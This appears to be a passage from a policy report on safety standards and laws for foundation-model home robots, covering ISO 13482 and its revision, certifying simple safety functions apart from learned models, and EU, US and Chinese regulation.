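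Some robot accidents appear in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. Both cover AI in general and rely heavily on news reports, so a child's minor burn in a private kitchen is unlikely to reach them. They also don't record how many hours robots have worked, so nobody can use them to calculate an injury rate. Makers could supply this missing data by publishing injuries, near misses and hours of use for each software version, whether or not the law requires it.

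## What standards and laws require, and what they leave out

A home robot has to comply with the safety laws of each country where it is sold. Makers usually show compliance by following published standards. No international standard yet deals specifically with home robots run by foundation models, so their makers have to rely on standards written for simpler machines.

### Which standards cover a home robot

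The closest match is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, a category that fits a robot carrying tea, and applies to users of any age or ability.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover a home robot? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014, personal care robots | Current | Yes |
| Revision of ISO 13482, service robots | Final draft | Yes, once ISO publishes it |
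| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | No |
| ISO/TS 15066, contact with industrial robots | Absorbed into ISO 10218 | No |
| ISO 25785-1, self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | No |
| ISO 25874, rules common to service and industrial robots | Working draft | Not where ISO 13482 applies |

ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as awaiting approval, and it does not seem to have announced publication since. Meanwhile, makers can use ISO's guidance on applying ISO 13482 to all service robots. The guidance includes extra help for companies with little experience of risk assessment.

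Most of the recent progress concerns factories. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the new edition, which now includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066. In a comment below the article, Akshay Chalana points out that a humanoid can now count as an industrial robot, but that the standard does not cover the hazards of its walking or any household use.

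ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* deals with walking. It covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which is true of any two-legged humanoid. However, it applies only in workplaces that restrict public access, and it refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to collect rules common to factories and other settings, but it also excludes service robots that ISO 13482 covers.

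ISO 13482 excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. 1X lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres a second, or about 22 kilometres an hour, for its NEO robot. Read literally, the standard wouldn't apply to a NEO that can run that fast. 1X could avoid the exclusion by permanently capping the robot's speed.

### What the revision covers

ISO sells its standards, and the free preview of the revision's 2024 draft contains only the headings, scope, references and some definitions. It shows that the draft has a clause on collisions, but it leaves out all the requirements, including any limit on how hard a robot may hit a child.

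| Clause | Subject | What the preview doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10.6 | Collisions | Any limits on force or speed, and whether they differ for children |
| 4.10.7 | Physical contact during human-robot interaction | How a maker has to justify the contact it permits |
| 4.12 | Autonomous decisions and actions | What counts as a wrong decision, and how to test for one |
| 6.2 | Stopping and braking | Whether a stop has to keep a load such as tea steady |
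| 6.8 | Force control | How accurate and how fast the control has to be |
| 6.12.5 | Several command devices | Which device takes priority |
| 6.12.7 | Protection against unauthorised use | Whether a familiar voice is enough to unlock the robot |
| 6.15 | Cybersecurity and data privacy | How long the maker has to supply security updates |

The preview still gives some idea of the draft's priorities. The draft has only about one page on autonomous decisions and ten on wearable robots, though page counts are a crude measure. It includes a subclause on verifying autonomous decisions, but its two annexes of example evaluation methods cover braking distance and robots that board lifts.

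The draft's definitions leave a lot to the manufacturer. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits, and a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, with no figure given. Its list of indispensable references includes standards on hot surfaces and on the gaps needed to avoid crushing someone, but not ISO/TS 15066 or any standard on AI. The clauses on contact could still set their own limits.

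The revision adds rules on cybersecurity and data protection, which the 2014 edition lacked, but it may protect pets and property less. The 2014 edition covers them "where appropriate", while the scope of ISO's draft is "limited primarily to human safety". A maker might therefore meet the new standard without considering whether the robot could injure a pet.

### Gaps for general-purpose robots

| Gap | What the standards offer | Why a general-purpose robot needs more |
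|---|---|---|
| Hazards assumed known at design | Risk assessment for the intended uses | A new request can create a hazard that nobody assessed |
| Semantic judgement | A clause on autonomous decisions | No agreed test shows whether a robot would notice bleach in a cup |
| Learned components | Performance levels for safety functions | No accepted method gives a neural network a level |
| Changes after sale | Verification of a finished design | A model update can change the robot's behaviour every month |
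| Falls at home | General clauses on stability | The dedicated draft on self-balancing robots excludes homes |
| Conflicting users | Clauses on command devices and unauthorised use | Two authorised people can still give opposite orders |

Standards bodies already recognise wrong decisions by robots as a hazard. BSI, the British standards organisation, lists them in its consumer brochure on personal care robots, along with battery charging and navigational errors. But it is hard to write a requirement for them that a laboratory can check.

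In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the revision acknowledges the right hazards but sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for those that arise between a robot and a person. A robot changes what people do, and their reactions change what it senses and does next. Testing the robot alone would therefore miss some hazards, such as a grandmother stumbling as she steps back from an approaching robot that kept its distance and broke no limit.

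Lee also asks who decides what counts as normal. A robot that predicts where people will walk needs some standard gait to compare them to, and a shuffling older person may not match it. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says the working groups don't systematically include them. Choosing a reference person is partly a value judgement, and a committee that doesn't make it openly will make it by default.

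*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, focuses more on falling. It points out that most robot standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. The humanoids in its survey weigh 66 kilograms on average, more than twice as much as NEO, and could trap a toddler, a pet or an older person if they fell.

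The group recommends classifying robots by what they can do instead of trying to define "humanoid". One possible scale puts a fixed arm at level 0, a wheeled robot that stays upright without power at level 1, and a robot that balances by stepping at level 3. A standard could then require fall tests for every level 3 robot, regardless of humanlike features such as a head.

The group's assessment of home assistants seems too mild. It calls their risks "moderate but layered" and lists privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and cluttered rooms as the main ones. The list omits falls, although the group warns in the same report about toddlers under a fallen machine. The group does count close care of older people among the highest-stakes uses.

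New standards will arrive after the first products. Aaron Prather, the leader of the IEEE study group on humanoid standards, expected the work to take another 18 to 36 months, or until between March 2027 and September 2028 (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). 1X promised its first US deliveries for 2026. Research isn't quickly making up for the missing standards either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

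### Certifying a simple function instead of the model

A performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, the number of backup channels and the share of faults that self-checks detect. This works for brakes and switches, which break at unpredictable times. A neural network doesn't wear out, but it can misread the same kind of scene every time, and the calculation doesn't account for such errors.

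Duplicating hardware is a standard way to reach a high performance level, but it doesn't protect against an error that both copies share. Suppose two computers run the same person detector, and the robot stops if either one detects a child. The robot can still stop if one computer breaks, but if the detector misclassifies a crouching child as a cushion, both computers will make the same error.

Testing can't easily replace the calculation. Showing that the network meets level d would take about three million hours of testing without a failure, and after retraining it would again be unclear whether the network meets that level.

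Standards writers can instead leave the model uncertified and certify a separate, simple safety function. The standard then doesn't need to specify how the robot chooses its movements. ISO and the electrical standards body IEC discuss this option in their 2024 technical report *Functional safety and AI systems*, which covers both conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment and AI used inside a safety function. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements that a certifier could enforce.

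ISO 10218 already works this way for factories. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels: d for a protective stop and for a speed limiter, and c for an emergency stop. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only level b. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment. The levels don't depend on whether a person wrote the robot's program or a network learned it.

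For the tea errand, a certified function could read the joint sensors and cap the arm's speed, and the maker could update the VLA without repeating that certification. The new "normal stop" in ISO 10218 is also worth borrowing. This safety function halts a machine without, for example, releasing its load, and a home standard could add a requirement to keep a mug level.

This works well for speed and force, but it doesn't cover every gap in the table. A speed limiter can't recognise bleach or tell a grandmother's order from her son's, and it doesn't settle Lee's question about the reference person. ISO 10218 allows a reduced speed of up to 0.25 metres a second, which is safe enough for many contacts with a factory worker but above the 0.16 that the contact formula allows for an adult's face.

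Humanoids are also difficult to stop safely, because they can fall if the power is cut. In Figure's Helix 02, a neural network keeps the robot upright. A certified stop that relied on that network would depend on the kind of component it was meant to avoid. A robot on a wide wheeled base could simply brake, which makes it much easier to certify.

A workable home standard would certify the simple limits and require makers to publish miss rates and false alarm rates for their learned checks. Those checks could prevent many accidents, but makers shouldn't count them towards a performance level until there is an accepted way to measure that level for learned checks.

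### European Union law

ISO standards are voluntary, but if the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. Such a standard is called harmonised. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218 became harmonised in September 2026, though under the older Machinery Directive. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia links the ISO 13482 revision to both that directive and its successor, but doesn't list it as harmonised under either.

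| Law | Applies from | Main effect on a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | The maker has to report attacks on its products and fix security flaws |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for products new to the market after that date | An injured person needn't prove that the maker was careless |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The maker has to assess risks, and some learned safety functions need an independent check |
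| AI Act, high-risk duties for AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Strict duties on data, records and human oversight, if the robot counts as high-risk |

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) is the most important of these for physical safety, but it may not cover all home robots. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a maker could argue that this exempts a robot with Wi-Fi that does housework. However, an annex in ISO's draft matches the draft's clauses to the Regulation's requirements, which suggests that the Regulation does apply to such robots.

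If the Regulation applies, a maker can assess most machines itself, but an independent body has to examine safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A child detector that keeps learning in the home would clearly need this examination. The wording is less clear about a network that stops learning before sale.

These rules could have the unwelcome side effect of discouraging makers from presenting a child detector as a safety function. Doing so may require an outside examination, while selling the same detector as a convenience may not. A maker that chose the second option would save money, but it would then need some other safety function to protect the child.

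The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its "defined task and movement space". This is easy to apply to a welding robot, but a maker of home robots would have to either define the task as something close to "any chore", which would hardly restrict the robot, or list specific chores, which would make it less useful.

Updates are another weak point. The Regulation treats a "substantial modification" much like a new machine, but only if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen or planned it. A manufacturer that plans monthly updates can foresee that the model will change but may not know how this will affect its behaviour. Authorities could close much of this gap by expecting a new safety assessment whenever an update affects how the robot moves near people.

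The AI Act may affect fewer home robots than people might expect. In the version the EU adopted in 2024, AI in a machine is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the machine needs an independent assessment before sale. Safety components include parts whose failure would endanger people, so a VLA that controls a robot carrying hot tea could qualify. But if the robot's only official safety functions are simple ones that don't rely on the VLA, it may not need the independent assessment. The VLA could then avoid the Act's strictest duties even if it is the most likely cause of an accident.

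An amendment called the Digital Omnibus also delayed those duties until August 2028 for AI in products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Lawmakers also wanted to spare machine makers two overlapping sets of AI rules, so some requirements may apply through the Machinery Regulation instead. A robot that infers people's emotions from their faces could fall under a separate high-risk list, whose duties start in December 2027.

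After an injury, the new Product Liability Directive may help a family more than either law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects they introduce in later updates. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. The girl's parents in Xiangyang never received the robot's logs, but a European family in their position could ask a court for them.

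The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These records are for authorities checking compliance, so they help injured people only indirectly. Families would also want a record of the model's original commands, which may not count as part of the safety system.

### The United States

The United States has no federal approval process or mandatory safety standard specifically for home robots. A maker can sell one without showing its tests to any authority. The Consumer Product Safety Act applies mainly after a product shows signs of danger. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the Commission can seek a recall. Injured people can also sue under state law.

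This system lets new products reach the market quickly and responds to harm that people can trace to a product. It works less well for rare or subtle faults. If a robot ignores a child's position once in 10,000 errands, each family may treat the incident as a freak accident, and only the maker would have the data to see a pattern.

Voluntary standards fill part of the gap. UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers service and entertainment robots, including consumer ones. Much other recent standards work concerns workplaces. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), for instance, describes rules for companies that use mobile robots in manufacturing. Prather and Keller want UL to develop consumer safety certifications for humanoids in homes, which would at least give buyers a label to look for.

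### China's standards for humanoids

China is moving faster towards compulsory rules. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids on 2 December 2026. Their subjects include electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive personal data and data recording. The public had from 3 to 9 December to comment.

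The ethics standard covers robots in home care, elderly care and childcare. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot and have a single control for switching off its emotional mode. It would also need informed consent to handle data in private settings, and users would have to agree in advance to intimate physical contact. Advance agreement isn't enough for a robot to wash someone, though, because the person may refuse at the time.

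Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The identifier wouldn't explain why a robot kicked a child, for example, so the planned standard on data recording could be more useful for investigating accidents, if it gives injured people access to the data.

The nine proposals belong to a much larger programme. In February, TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) reported a framework that covers a robot's whole life. People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028. Regulators have since approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics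 Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

Other measures are guidelines or local programs. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes principles for researchers, including human oversight. A new service in Beijing can give each humanoid robot an identity that lasts from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

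The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know the machines well, but they have an interest in rules that their current products can meet. The mechanical safety standard will be a better indication of how strict the programme is. It could set binding contact limits for children and older people, which would require someone to collect the injury data that ISO lacked when it published ISO 13482.
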